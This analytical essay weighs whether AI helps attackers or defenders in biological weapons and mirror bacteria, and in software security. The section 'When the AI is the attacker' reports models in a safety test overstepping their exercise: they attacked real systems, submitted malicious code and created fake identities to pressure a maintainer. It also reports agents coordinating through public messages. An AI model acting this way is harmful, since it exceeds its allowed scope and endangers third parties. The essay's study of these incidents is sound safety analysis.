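If Moulange is right, the people to worry about most already have some training and perhaps a job in a laboratory. His example is the scientist suspected of the 2001 attacks by post in the United States, who worked at the country's leading biodefence laboratory. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had stopped several scientists from using Claude for research that could help someone develop biological weapons. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026), the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate.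 Anthropic's cases show how hard it is to distinguish a dangerous user from an ordinary one when both are competent biologists, though they don't show that anyone was planning an attack.

### Designing new genomes

AI might help people design worse pathogens as well as make existing ones. Moulange describes an experiment from September 2025 in which scientists used an AI model to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, then built them. Many of the viruses worked, and some outperformed their natural relatives. The most unusual differed by about 7% from anything known in nature.

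Moulange considers this the start of a revolutionary ability to engineer whole genomes, though he calls the result itself very narrow. Nielsen found that experts disagree sharply about how soon AI will be able to go much further.

One reason for doubt is that designs are harder to test for viruses that infect people. Viruses that infect bacteria have small genomes, and scientists can quickly see in a dish which designs work, but nobody can test in a dish how well a new virus would spread among people. A designer would therefore have to rely much more on the model's predictions, which are least reliable for viruses unlike any that scientists have studied.

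People also disagree about whether deliberate design could produce anything worse than evolution has. Some think it unlikely and call nature the world's worst bioterrorist. Moulange rejects this, pointing out that engineers make materials much stronger than any found in nature. His conclusion seems reasonable, since evolution favours viruses that spread and doesn't particularly favour those that kill the most people. But even if worse viruses are possible, finding one could still be very hard.

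General-purpose models are already good at narrow design problems. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 matched the best of 57 leading people in the field on a task that involved designing short genetic sequences. Anthropic treats this ability as necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological agents. In open-ended work, the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new.

Better design tools would do little to help a small group get started. Someone who can't make a known virus can't make a new one either, because a new one requires the same laboratory skills and much more testing. Design tools are therefore likely to help states and well-funded teams first. Moulange estimates a 1 to 2% chance that AI will help cause a viral pandemic in 2026, and expects the yearly risk to rise. His estimate agrees with a survey of experts, but it is a judgement about something that has never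 happened.

### Where Anthropic places its models

Anthropic uses two thresholds to judge how dangerous a model is in relation to chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon of this kind and use it to cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon of this kind.

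Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. In November the company reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for the more powerful Mythos 5.2. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold, so it applies the stronger protections as a precaution. These assessments do not contradict the results of Hong and colleagues, who tested older models and could not rule out a substantial effect.

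The protections matter because Anthropic's conclusions are about what a model can do without them. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2, which is open to everyone, has strong biology safeguards, and organisations have to apply for access to Mythos 5.2. Anyone can download and alter open-weight models, so people can remove their safeguards.

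*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an external review, agrees that the model probably does not cross the CB-2 threshold. But it objects that this decision depends on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic did not ask any outside organisation to check the decision. It also estimates that the human participants in the genetic design task had 2 to 10 times as many resources as the model, so the model's score may understate its abilities.

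Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of new models, agrees about Mythos 5.2 but complains that Anthropic has not said what result would have triggered the threshold. Each model is a little better than the last, and he expects that someone will eventually find a way around the remaining weaknesses. He is not convinced that these tests would give advance warning of this.

Mowshowitz also objects, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, that Anthropic changed the definition of the CB-2 threshold in 2026. It had covered models that could significantly help people develop new weapons, and now it covers only models that can stand in for world-leading specialists, which is harder to reach. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and called its decision that the model fell short of CB-2 much less clear than earlier ones. The model might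 have crossed the threshold under the old definition. A team that already has competent biologists could gain a great deal from a model that falls short of the new threshold.

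## Whether people can be protected from engineered pathogens and mirror bacteria

People have usually treated biology as the standard example of a field where attack is cheaper than defence. This is because once someone has made and released a dangerous pathogen, with or without AI, it copies itself and the people who catch it spread it to others, so the attacker has little left to pay for. Everyone else has to notice it, work out how to stop it and then protect millions or billions of people.

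### Why biology seems to favour the attacker

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that pathogens spread by themselves, while detection, vaccination and treatment all require people to organise quickly on a huge scale. He says responses are rarely fast enough to prevent much of the damage, so he expects prevention to remain the main protection until technology improves. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a similar argument and adds that many viruses still have no cure.

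People might have very little time to respond to an outbreak. If infections double every three days, one case becomes more than 8 billion after 33 doublings, or 99 days. Real epidemics slow down as they run out of people to infect, but they can still spread very fast. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads biosecurity work at the funder Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the omicron variant of Covid infected about 80% of China's population within six weeks. The first Covid vaccines took almost a year to develop, and an international effort aims to cut that to 100 days for future vaccines.

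Snyder-Beattie also uses smallpox to illustrate the difference in cost. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States spent well over $1 billion on more than 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine. A researcher later made a related virus for about $100,000. On these figures, the defence costs 10,000 times as much as the attack. Even if a real attacker had to spend ten times more, the ratio would be 1,000 to 1.

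This comparison covers only one disease, and it is rough because making a virus is only part of an attack. Broader evidence is scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) cites one study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biology. That study, RAND's *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), describes broad asymmetries between offence and defence.

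### A plan built on barriers

Snyder-Beattie thinks the cost ratio shows only that defence is expensive compared with attack, and that people are wrong to conclude from it that defence fails. For decades, he says, a country could buy almost nothing that would protect it from nuclear missiles. He thinks enough money would protect most people from biological threats, and that the amount could be surprisingly small.

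He imagines one person in a box where an attacker and a defender can each release whatever they like. The attacker would probably win. But if ten people sit in ten connected boxes and the attacker can reach only the first, the defender may lose that person but can wall off the other nine. Real populations are more like the ten boxes, because people live spread out and a microbe can't get through a wall. Microbes are also too small to protect themselves from heat, ultraviolet light or disinfectant.

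His plan has four parts: respirators, clean indoor air, early detection and medicines. He expects medicines to end the crisis eventually. The other three have to keep people alive, and the power and water running, until the medicines are ready.

The respirators are reusable rubbery masks that seal against the face. Each lets through about 1% of the particles in the air, which gives a protection factor of 100. If two people in conversation both wear masks that also filter the air they breathe out, the factors multiply to 10,000. Snyder-Beattie thinks this might be enough to stop any disease that spreads through people's breath, because a person can breathe out only a limited number of particles. One set of filters lasts about six months.

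The figure of 10,000 applies only while both people have their masks on. Measles is extremely contagious, and one case infects about 15 others if nobody is immune. Suppose a new disease is equally contagious, and people wear respirators during 90% of the contacts in which they could pass it on. The masks stop nearly all the transmission in those contacts, but in the other 10% each case still infects 1.5 people, so the epidemic keeps growing. If people wear them during 95% of contacts, each case infects about 0.75 people and the epidemic dies out. A better mask would hardly change either number. (This assumes that every contact is equally risky.)

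The plan relies heavily on how people behave. Many people wore masks badly during Covid, or not at all. Snyder-Beattie expects them to take much more care if infection means almost certain death. He notes that SARS, a related virus that Wiblin describes as about ten times as deadly, prompted a stronger response, and that countries such as South Korea contained it. His expectation seems plausible for a disease that kills quickly, but less so for one whose worst symptoms appear late, because people would have little reason to wear masks while it was spreading.

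### What it would cost to equip a country

Snyder-Beattie hopes to cut the price of a respirator to between $5 and $10, and says it can be stored for 20 years. At $10, that comes to 50 cents per person per year. He says a mask for every American would cost about a hundredth of the roughly $10 billion a year that the United States spends on missile defence.

His written version of the plan, *The Four Pillars*, is more cautious. It gives current prices of about $20 to $80 and a storage life of more than ten years. It also cites estimates that protecting between 12 and 45 million critical workers would be enough to keep American infrastructure running while everyone else stayed at home. The table below uses both sets of assumptions and a population of 340 million:

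| Who gets a respirator | Price each | Cost to buy | Time in storage | Cost per year | Share of missile defence spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $5 | $1.7 billion | 20 years | $85 million | 0.9% |
| Everyone | $10 | $3.4 billion | 20 years | $170 million | 1.7% |
| Everyone | $50 | $17 billion | 10 years | $1.7 billion | 17% |
| 40 million critical workers | $50 | $2 billion | 10 years | $200 million | 2% |

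The comparison with missile defence holds if the price falls as far as he hopes and the masks last 20 years. At today's prices, masks for everyone would cost considerably more, though still much less than missile defence. These figures exclude warehouses, delivery and spare filters. The model he recommends fits only about 90% of faces at the first attempt, so some people would need a different one.

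Even the $3.4 billion version costs thousands of times more than a $1 million attack, so biology would still be offence-dominant measured strictly by cost. But Snyder-Beattie's figures suggest that a rich country can afford to spend that much more than the attacker. Respirators also work against many pathogens, while a smallpox vaccine protects only against smallpox and its close relatives. The same stockpile of respirators would therefore help in a second attack or an ordinary pandemic.

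It also weakens Amodei's argument about speed. Amodei supports better protective equipment and cleaner air but says people should not expect too much from defence, because the response has to happen so fast. This is a serious problem for a vaccine nobody has designed yet, but a much smaller one for a mask already in someone's cupboard. A mask in a distant warehouse is somewhere in between, and Snyder-Beattie's goal is for most of the world's critical workers to have one within 24 hours.

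Wiblin suggested there might be a billion essential workers worldwide. At $10 each, masks for all of them would cost $10 billion. Most countries are poorer than the United States, and if only rich countries bought masks, the disease could still do enormous harm elsewhere and cut off supplies that the rich countries need. Some Covid vaccines, for example, had more than 200 components from many countries.

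### Clean air, early warning and medicines

People have to take their masks off to eat and sleep, so they need somewhere safe to do it. For a disease that spreads only between people, staying at home may be enough. Shared buildings such as hospitals would need cleaner air.

Snyder-Beattie suggests filling rooms with an invisible vapour of glycol, the chemical in theatre fog machines. Studies in military barracks in the 1940s found that it could reduce live microbes in the air about 10,000-fold. He considers this close to the best case and expects a reduction of about 30-fold when air is moving in and out of a building. American industry already makes enough of one type of glycol to treat all the country's industrial buildings and some of its homes continuously. He believes the vapour is very safe to breathe but wants more research on long-term exposure. Ultraviolet lamps could also clean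 the air, though he doubts that anyone could install them everywhere within two years.

Early detection would tell people when to put the masks on. Doctors usually discover a new disease when several patients have symptoms they can't explain. In Wuhan, scientists had sequenced the Covid virus within two weeks of the first cluster of cases. Waiting for symptoms fails if people spread a disease long before they feel ill. HIV takes eight to ten years to cause severe symptoms, and it had spread for decades before anyone identified it. Researchers can search for such diseases by sequencing all the genetic material in sewage and looking for anything unusual. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, which Snyder-Beattie's programme funds, was doing this at more than 20 sites in the United States in 2025. Snyder-Beattie expected that by the end of that year it could detect a new pathogen before 1% of the population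 had caught it, which he called "not very good".

He would like to detect a pathogen at 0.1%. With the simple doubling model that he uses, the time this gains depends on how fast the disease spreads:

| Share of people infected at detection | Days until half are infected, if cases double every 3 days | The same, if cases double every 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17 | 169 |
| 0.1% | 27 | 269 |
| 0.01% | 37 | 369 |

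Detecting a disease when a tenth as many people have it means finding it ten days earlier if it spreads fast and a hundred days earlier if it spreads slowly. Wiblin pointed out that detecting it this early also takes about ten times as much sequencing, and Snyder-Beattie agreed that this is a real weakness. Sequencing is therefore most useful against a slow, hidden pathogen. For a fast one with obvious symptoms, Snyder-Beattie thinks hospitals will remain the better way to find an outbreak early enough to contain it.

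Medicines come last because nobody can make them before knowing what they have to treat. Scientists have spent 40 years trying to make a vaccine for HIV, which infects the immune cells that a vaccine relies on.

In the long run, however, Snyder-Beattie thinks medicines could favour the defender. Anything that copies itself has to take in material and build new parts, and he argues that some molecule should always be able to block this process. Antibiotics already work this way. The defender can also respond after seeing the pathogen and choose several targets at once, while the pathogen can't redesign itself. An attacker could use the same method to find molecules that disrupt the human body, but these poisons wouldn't copy themselves and spread.

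He calls this "wrench hypothesis" speculative. Even if the right molecule always exists, somebody still has to find it, check that it doesn't harm people and manufacture enough of it. AI would probably speed up the search more than the testing or manufacturing.

### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Nobody has made one, and it could not evolve from ordinary bacteria because all of its machinery would have to change at once.

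Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules. Many of the body's defences might therefore not recognise a mirror bacterium, just as a left-handed glove doesn't fit a right hand. The bacterium could still grow in the blood by feeding on simple nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form. It might also infect animals and plants, because their immune systems depend on shape too. Snyder-Beattie compares the result to a world in which everyone has lost their immune system.

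The danger of mirror bacteria became widely known in December 2024, when 38 scientists published a warning in Science, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024). Some of them had spent years working towards the technology themselves. The group also produced a 299-page technical report and, as Zimmer (2024) reported in the New York Times, called for a ban on research that could lead to mirror bacteria. Two of the scientists later wrote in Think Global Health that someone could build one within 10 to 30 years.

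A more recent review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), reports that scientists have made mirror versions of DNA, proteins and some of a cell's machinery, but nothing that can reproduce. Experts expect AI to help overcome some of the remaining obstacles. Current AI models are poor at predicting how mirror components behave because there is little data to train them on.

People who take the danger of mirror bacteria seriously disagree about how bad it would be. Amodei writes that in the worst case mirror life could crowd out everything else and destroy all life on Earth. Snyder-Beattie doesn't expect it to take over. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect mirror bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria couldn't digest them. But mirror bacteria would find much less food, and they would adapt more slowly because they couldn't exchange genes with other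 bacteria. He imagines tiny amounts of them almost everywhere. Mirror bacteria don't exist, so estimates of the risk are very uncertain. If someone released them tomorrow, Snyder-Beattie thinks the chance of catastrophe would be more than 10% but probably not more than 80%.

Scientists have also not agreed on where research should stop. Most mirror proteins would be harmless, and some could become medicines that last longer in the body. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, would bring a complete mirror organism much closer. Snyder-Beattie says that nearly all the scientists in the field now oppose making such an organism. He thinks this has cut the risk by a factor of two to four.

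Mirror bacteria would strongly favour the attacker, and much of the protection against them comes from how hard they are to make. For now the startup cost is very high. Some scientists put it at about $500 million, according to Snyder-Beattie, while Aum Shinrikyo spent about $3 million a year on its chemical and biological weapons. A government could afford it but would have little reason to make a weapon that it couldn't safely test and that might kill its own leaders. Snyder-Beattie worries that laboratories will make all the components over the coming decades and that AI will then explain how to put them together.

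### Why masks and antibiotics would help less

If mirror bacteria lived in soil and dust, people would breathe them in from their surroundings as well as from each other. Only the person breathing them in would be wearing a respirator, not the source, so exposure would fall by a factor of 100 instead of 10,000. Snyder-Beattie is less confident that this would be enough. Some respirators reduce exposure by a factor of 300 or even 1,000, but he expects them to cost more. People might also need a supply of filtered air.

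Staying at home would not be enough, because mirror bacteria could blow in from outside. Every building where people slept would need to keep them out, as hospital clean rooms do. Laboratories already keep mice without immune systems alive in rooms with filtered air, and these mice cost only about ten times as much as ordinary ones. Snyder-Beattie thinks many households could improvise something similar with fans and home-made filters. He estimates that about 60% of American houses have a furnace fan strong enough to push air through a very fine filter. Nobody had tested the idea properly when he described it, and he wanted to hire someone to do so.

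Antibiotics might treat an infected person but could not protect a whole population. Snyder-Beattie estimates that all the antibiotics the United States makes, including those for farm animals, would cover only about 10% of its people, or about 34 million. That might be just enough for the critical workers. They would have to take the drugs every day for the rest of their lives, because people with comparable immune problems tend to die if they wait until they are ill. A long breakdown at the factories could kill these workers. He also doubts that the fast vaccine technology used against Covid would suit mirror bacteria.

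There would be no way to treat all the world's crops and forests, but food might run out more slowly than expected. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, even if every crop died at once, the United States has enough stored food, including animal feed, to last at least 18 months. After that, people could grow bacteria on natural gas for food. The technology exists, but people would have to build the factories while trying to survive the mirror bacteria.

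### An attacker that adapts

The usual way to prepare for epidemics is to list the most threatening pathogens and develop a vaccine or drug for each. Snyder-Beattie thinks this works for natural diseases but would fail against a determined attacker, who could choose something not on the list. Soviet scientists, for example, engineered plague bacteria to resist more than 15 kinds of antibiotic. Filters and masks are harder to get around, because whatever an attacker designs still has to enter people's bodies, usually through the lungs.

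The other parts of the plan are easier to evade. An attacker could use AI to design a pathogen that people who sequence sewage would not recognise. Snyder-Beattie replies that checking whether something is dangerous should be easier for AI than designing it, just as checking the answer to a puzzle is easier than solving it. This is reasonable if both sides have equally good AI, but the defender has to check every sample, all the time, because an attacker needs to evade the check only once.

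A serious attacker might combine disease with other attacks. Soviet planners intended to use biological weapons after a nuclear attack, and Snyder-Beattie admits that his plan is not designed for that. An AI trying to take over might add cyberattacks or drones, which could stop people from delivering masks or keeping the electricity on. Many more people might also have to leave home to fight it. He therefore prefers a stock of masks for everyone to one for critical workers alone.

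Like Buterin, Snyder-Beattie thinks that good defences could also make biological weapons less appealing to an AI.

### What people have built so far

Much of the plan had not yet been carried out when Snyder-Beattie described it in August 2025. He knew of only one sizeable order for these respirators, from the US Department of Defense, though others may have followed since. During Covid, the American national stockpile did not hold enough masks even for essential workers. Finland and Switzerland have shelters for all their citizens that can keep out biological agents, but these could protect only about 0.2% of the world's population, and only until the food ran out.

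AI companies have begun to help with some of the other parts. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a model for biological research, which has been available to eligible organisations worldwide since September. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* (2026) describes a programme, launched in May, that uses the model for defence. OpenAI pays for approved developers to use the model on projects such as detecting outbreaks and screening DNA orders. It also gives access to government laboratories and to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which is working on the 100-day vaccine goal.

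These projects could speed up detection and the development of medicines, the parts of the plan where better science would help most. They do much less for masks and filters, which companies already know how to make. OpenAI's longer plan from June, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), says AI may help people develop and deploy respirators and clean-air systems, but OpenAI does not promise in it to buy any. The plan also acknowledges that progress in biology depends on laboratories, materials and manufacturing.

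Snyder-Beattie thought a concerted effort could put the respirators, building methods and detection in place by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. The largest item was a stock of 30 million respirators for American critical workers, costing up to $500 million.

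## Whether AI helps those who break into software more than those who defend it

Someone has to make and deliver every respirator, but a software company can write one repair, or patch, and send it to millions of customers for almost nothing. That should make computers much easier to protect than people, although a patch protects only the customers who install it, and many are slow to do so.

### The time between a patch and its installation

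A flaw in a program is usually a mistake that its programmers did not notice. An attacker who finds it first can use it until somebody else finds out. If a defender finds it first, the developer can release a patch. But the release also reveals the flaw to attackers, so customers who haven't installed the patch may be in more danger than before.

How long they stay in danger depends on how quickly an attacker can turn a known flaw into a working attack, and how quickly they install the patch. Murphy and Stone cite research from 2017 in which the attacker's part took about three weeks on average. The table shows what would change if AI cut this to one day:

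| Time taken to install the patch | Days exposed if an attack takes three weeks to develop | Days exposed if it takes one day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 | 0 |
| 14 days | 0 | 13 |
| 60 days | 39 | 59 |

A business that installs patches after two weeks used to be fairly safe. With faster attackers, it is exposed for 13 days after each release. Many businesses are slower. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

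AI is also increasing the number of patches. Richard Horne, who runs Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in one month.

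Each of these patches protects the computers it is installed on, but it also draws attackers' attention to those that still have the flaw. Defenders who use AI to find flaws faster can therefore make organisations that are slow to install patches less safe for a time. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*. By December 2026 the agency wanted them to patch systems connected to the internet within hours.

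### Why AI makes both finding and fixing cheaper

Finding or fixing a flaw requires understanding what a program does and how that differs from what its programmers intended. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to train their models to understand and write code. Murphy and Stone point out that the same skill helps people find flaws and exploit them. Training models in this skill is also easier than training them in biology, because they can practise on a computer and quickly get feedback on whether an attempt worked.

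In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems could both find and fix software flaws, but they found more than they fixed. The teams' automated systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11.

Models have become much better at attack since then. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes a test in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group.

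The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests whether models can carry out a whole attack by asking them to break into simulated company networks. The hardest network, Zero Energy, took five months to build, and AISI did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every run they completed, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50.

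AISI had switched off the safeguards that developers apply to public versions of the models. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* explains that the test was also easier than a real attack in some ways. No security team was watching the network, which was smaller than most company networks and had no real users. A set-up mistake gave the models more internal access than AISI intended. The NCSC thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could get into some British company networks, but it says the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

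The safeguards may not keep this ability out of attackers' hands for long. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose safeguards people can remove, were four to seven months behind the leading models at cyber tasks, as it reports in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

For the same $168, a company could have a model attack its network and find a way in. But the company would then have to close that opening without breaking anything its staff or customers need, which could cost far more.

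### Why defenders find AI harder to use

Dave Chismon, another senior official at the NCSC, argues that attackers can currently use AI much more freely than defenders. His reasons, summarised in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), are that automated tools work well with a clear measure of success, which attackers have because they either get in or don't, and that defenders often can't tell whether a change has made the network safer.

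Mistakes also harm defenders more than attackers. An attacker may lose very little when an attack fails, but a defender changes systems that people are using, and a bad patch or an overly strict rule can shut down a business as effectively as an attack. Chismon therefore thinks a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, which slows the defence down. He says nobody yet knows how to make fully automatic defence safe enough to rely on.

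This seems the best reason to expect attackers to gain more at first. It would apply even if both sides used the same model. It applies less to software companies that use AI to check their code before release, because a mistake at that stage can't shut down anyone's business.

In its annual review, the NCSC is more hopeful about the longer term. It concludes that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own the systems, can monitor and change them, and can decide what counts as normal behaviour. The agency adds that defenders will have this advantage only if they invest in it. A British government project that used AI to search live government systems found hundreds of possible security problems, some critical. The agency is building a national network of defensive AI agents called Cyber Shield, with £60 million for its first phase.

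### Why there is no single answer

Lohn looked for an overall effect of AI on the balance between attackers and defenders and concluded that there isn't one. He took 18 arguments for offensive or defensive advantage from the literature and added 48 statements about the nature of cyber conflict from a paper by Jason Healey, Divyam Nandrajog and Robert Jervis. For each, he considered what would change as AI improved. This gave him 44 expected effects, some of which help attackers and some defenders. He calls the individual judgements preliminary and uncertain.

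Attackers want different things, so a defence that works against one may not work against another. A thief wants money, a spy wants to read messages without anyone noticing, and a saboteur wants something to stop working. Better monitoring might catch the spy but do little against a saboteur who needs only a few minutes. Reliable backups would help against the saboteur but wouldn't stop the spy.

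Many of the 44 effects also depend on what defenders decide to do. CSET, the research centre at Georgetown University where Lohn works, expects AI to make software more plentiful and more complicated, which gives defenders more to protect. Organisations may also build AI into their systems, and AI components often have weaknesses of their own. An AI system that controls a great deal is a more valuable target. If a company removes the manual controls because AI now operates the system, its staff may have no way to keep it running during an attack.

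AI could take over defensive work that overwhelms people today, such as checking every alert. Defenders can also put delays and obstacles in an intruder's way, like a lock that allows only five guesses an hour. CSET thinks this could let defenders gain more from AI than attackers do. But the AI would have to do the work reliably, and defenders would have to keep up as people discovered new flaws faster, which CSET considers far from guaranteed.

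### Organisations that cannot keep up

The largest technology companies are likely to meet these conditions. They employ teams of specialists and can try new defences quickly. Google, for example, used AI to find a flaw in a widely used database program and had it fixed before the affected version was released. Murphy and Stone argue that most organisations, by contrast, are "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have few security staff and install patches late.

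Neglecting security has often been a reasonable gamble for these organisations, because skilled criminals could make more money elsewhere. In the model that Murphy and Stone start from, a criminal attacks only if the expected return is greater than the cost. Suppose breaking into a small company brings in $20,000 and works one time in 20, so an attempt is worth $1,000 on average. If an attempt takes $5,000 of skilled labour, the criminal would lose money on average and won't attack. If an AI can do it for $168, as in AISI's test, the criminal makes an average profit of $832 per attempt and can attack about 30 companies for what one attempt used to cost. The company is now worth attacking even though its defences haven't changed.

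Fear of arrest has also kept the number of attacks down. Investigators have identified many attackers from human habits that show in their work. If an AI carries out most of an attack, some of those clues may disappear.

Murphy and Stone expect many of these organisations to spend more on security only after attacks have done them substantial damage. A company that loses its customers' data usually doesn't pay for most of the harm to those customers, so it has less reason to prevent that harm. The British government plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches that their insecure products cause, a measure close to Buterin's first suggestion.

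AI companies can give defenders early access to new models, but this does little for an organisation with nobody to use them. It probably gains most from improvements it doesn't have to manage, such as software that updates automatically. Some of its equipment may be too old to update. The NCSC advises organisations to replace such systems or disconnect them from the internet, but many can't afford to.

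This matters for more than the organisations' own profits. Lohn notes that state and local governments run much of the critical infrastructure in the United States, including water and transport. Their systems are complex and varied, and defending them all well is hard.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

For much of 2026 there was little sign of the expected wave of attacks. In September, and again at the start of November, officials said they had seen software companies fix record numbers of flaws, but no matching rise in attacks exploiting those flaws. Then on 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

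The two reports may be compatible, because the NCSC said these attacks exploited no new weaknesses. The attackers combined freely available security-testing software with cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones. These tools made them faster and more thorough but, according to the NCSC, gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked before. It judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that later tools might be stealthier.

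On 5 December, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns worldwide since at least October. The targets included government, law enforcement and other critical infrastructure. (A presidential order tells American agencies to call AI in general "super intelligence".) The FBI did not say how many incidents there had been or name any victims. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

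Together, these reports are good evidence that attacks using AI have become more common, but much weaker evidence that damage has increased. In *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, Faisal (2026) reports that the NCSC said some attacks interrupted services and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network. The NCSC did not estimate what the attacks cost. A foothold may cause no harm, or it may lead to serious harm months later.

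If Murphy and Stone are right, the number of attacks should rise faster than the damage, because the companies that become worth attacking as attacks get cheaper are mostly those with less to steal. Ten times as many attacks would do no more damage in total if each did a tenth as much. Even so, an attack could severely harm a small hospital or a town's water supplier, and criminals may move on to larger targets as their tools improve.

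Visible disruption is not reliable evidence either. Widespread technology failures affected American services in the weeks before the FBI's warning. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that officials attributed most of them to technical faults, though the Department of Agriculture reported a security incident.

The NCSC found that good practice would have stopped nearly all these attacks. But much of the advice was already familiar and many organisations had not followed it, so they may not follow it now. The finding also covers only the attacks that the agency saw, and stealthier ones might be harder to prevent.

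### When the AI is the attacker

The attackers in these reports were people using AI as a tool. In July 2026, however, an AI model attacked a real software project without being asked to. AISI was giving several models a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It had switched off their safeguards and deliberately left them connected to the internet, as it usually did in such tests at the time.

AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organisations. They occurred in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a publicly used software project and created fake identities to pressure the person in charge into accepting it. That person refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

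Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This was partly because the exercise was hard, AISI had not told the model to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led it to believe that it couldn't succeed within the limits. But in some runs the model went beyond the exercise even though it had the information it needed to finish as intended.

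It is also unclear whether the model treated the people as real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation and gave bad reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the behaviour was most prominent in Mythos 5.

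As far as AISI could tell, the model was trying to finish the task. The incident doesn't show that it was seeking power or meant to do harm. But an attack can do just as much damage when it is a means to an ordinary goal. Estimates of the danger based only on people who want to cause a catastrophe leave out attacks like this, which nobody intended. Threatening the operators with punishment might make them more careful, but it wouldn't deter the model.

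AISI also found that one AI agent had left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and that later agents used what it had left behind. This is a small example of the cooperation between AI systems that Shulman assumes in his takeover scenario, although these agents all had the same task and no shared plan against anyone.

Ordinary precautions stopped the worst attempts. A human reviewer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. But AISI says that in several cases the attempts were only narrowly stopped, because people were alert, and no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable model. This was not the only such incident. During the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests.

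### Whether software attacks alone could be catastrophic

Nobody has yet caused a catastrophe by attacking software. According to Lohn, many researchers describe the effects of past attacks as small and reversible. Cyberattacks also played a fairly limited part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine. An organisation with good backups can usually restore its computers, and an attacker often has to find a new way in once the defenders close the old one.

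To devastate civilisation in Bostrom's sense, a software attack would probably have to cut off electricity, water or food for a long time in many countries at once. AI makes that easier to imagine, because an attacker with a small staff can deal with only a few targets at a time, while one with thousands of copies of an AI could attack thousands of organisations. Many organisations use the same programs, so one flaw might let the attacker into all of them. Newly discovered weaknesses in widely used cryptography could have a similar effect.

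Repairs would also take longer if the attack damaged physical equipment, because people would have to manufacture and install replacements while the power, telephones and transport they needed were failing too.

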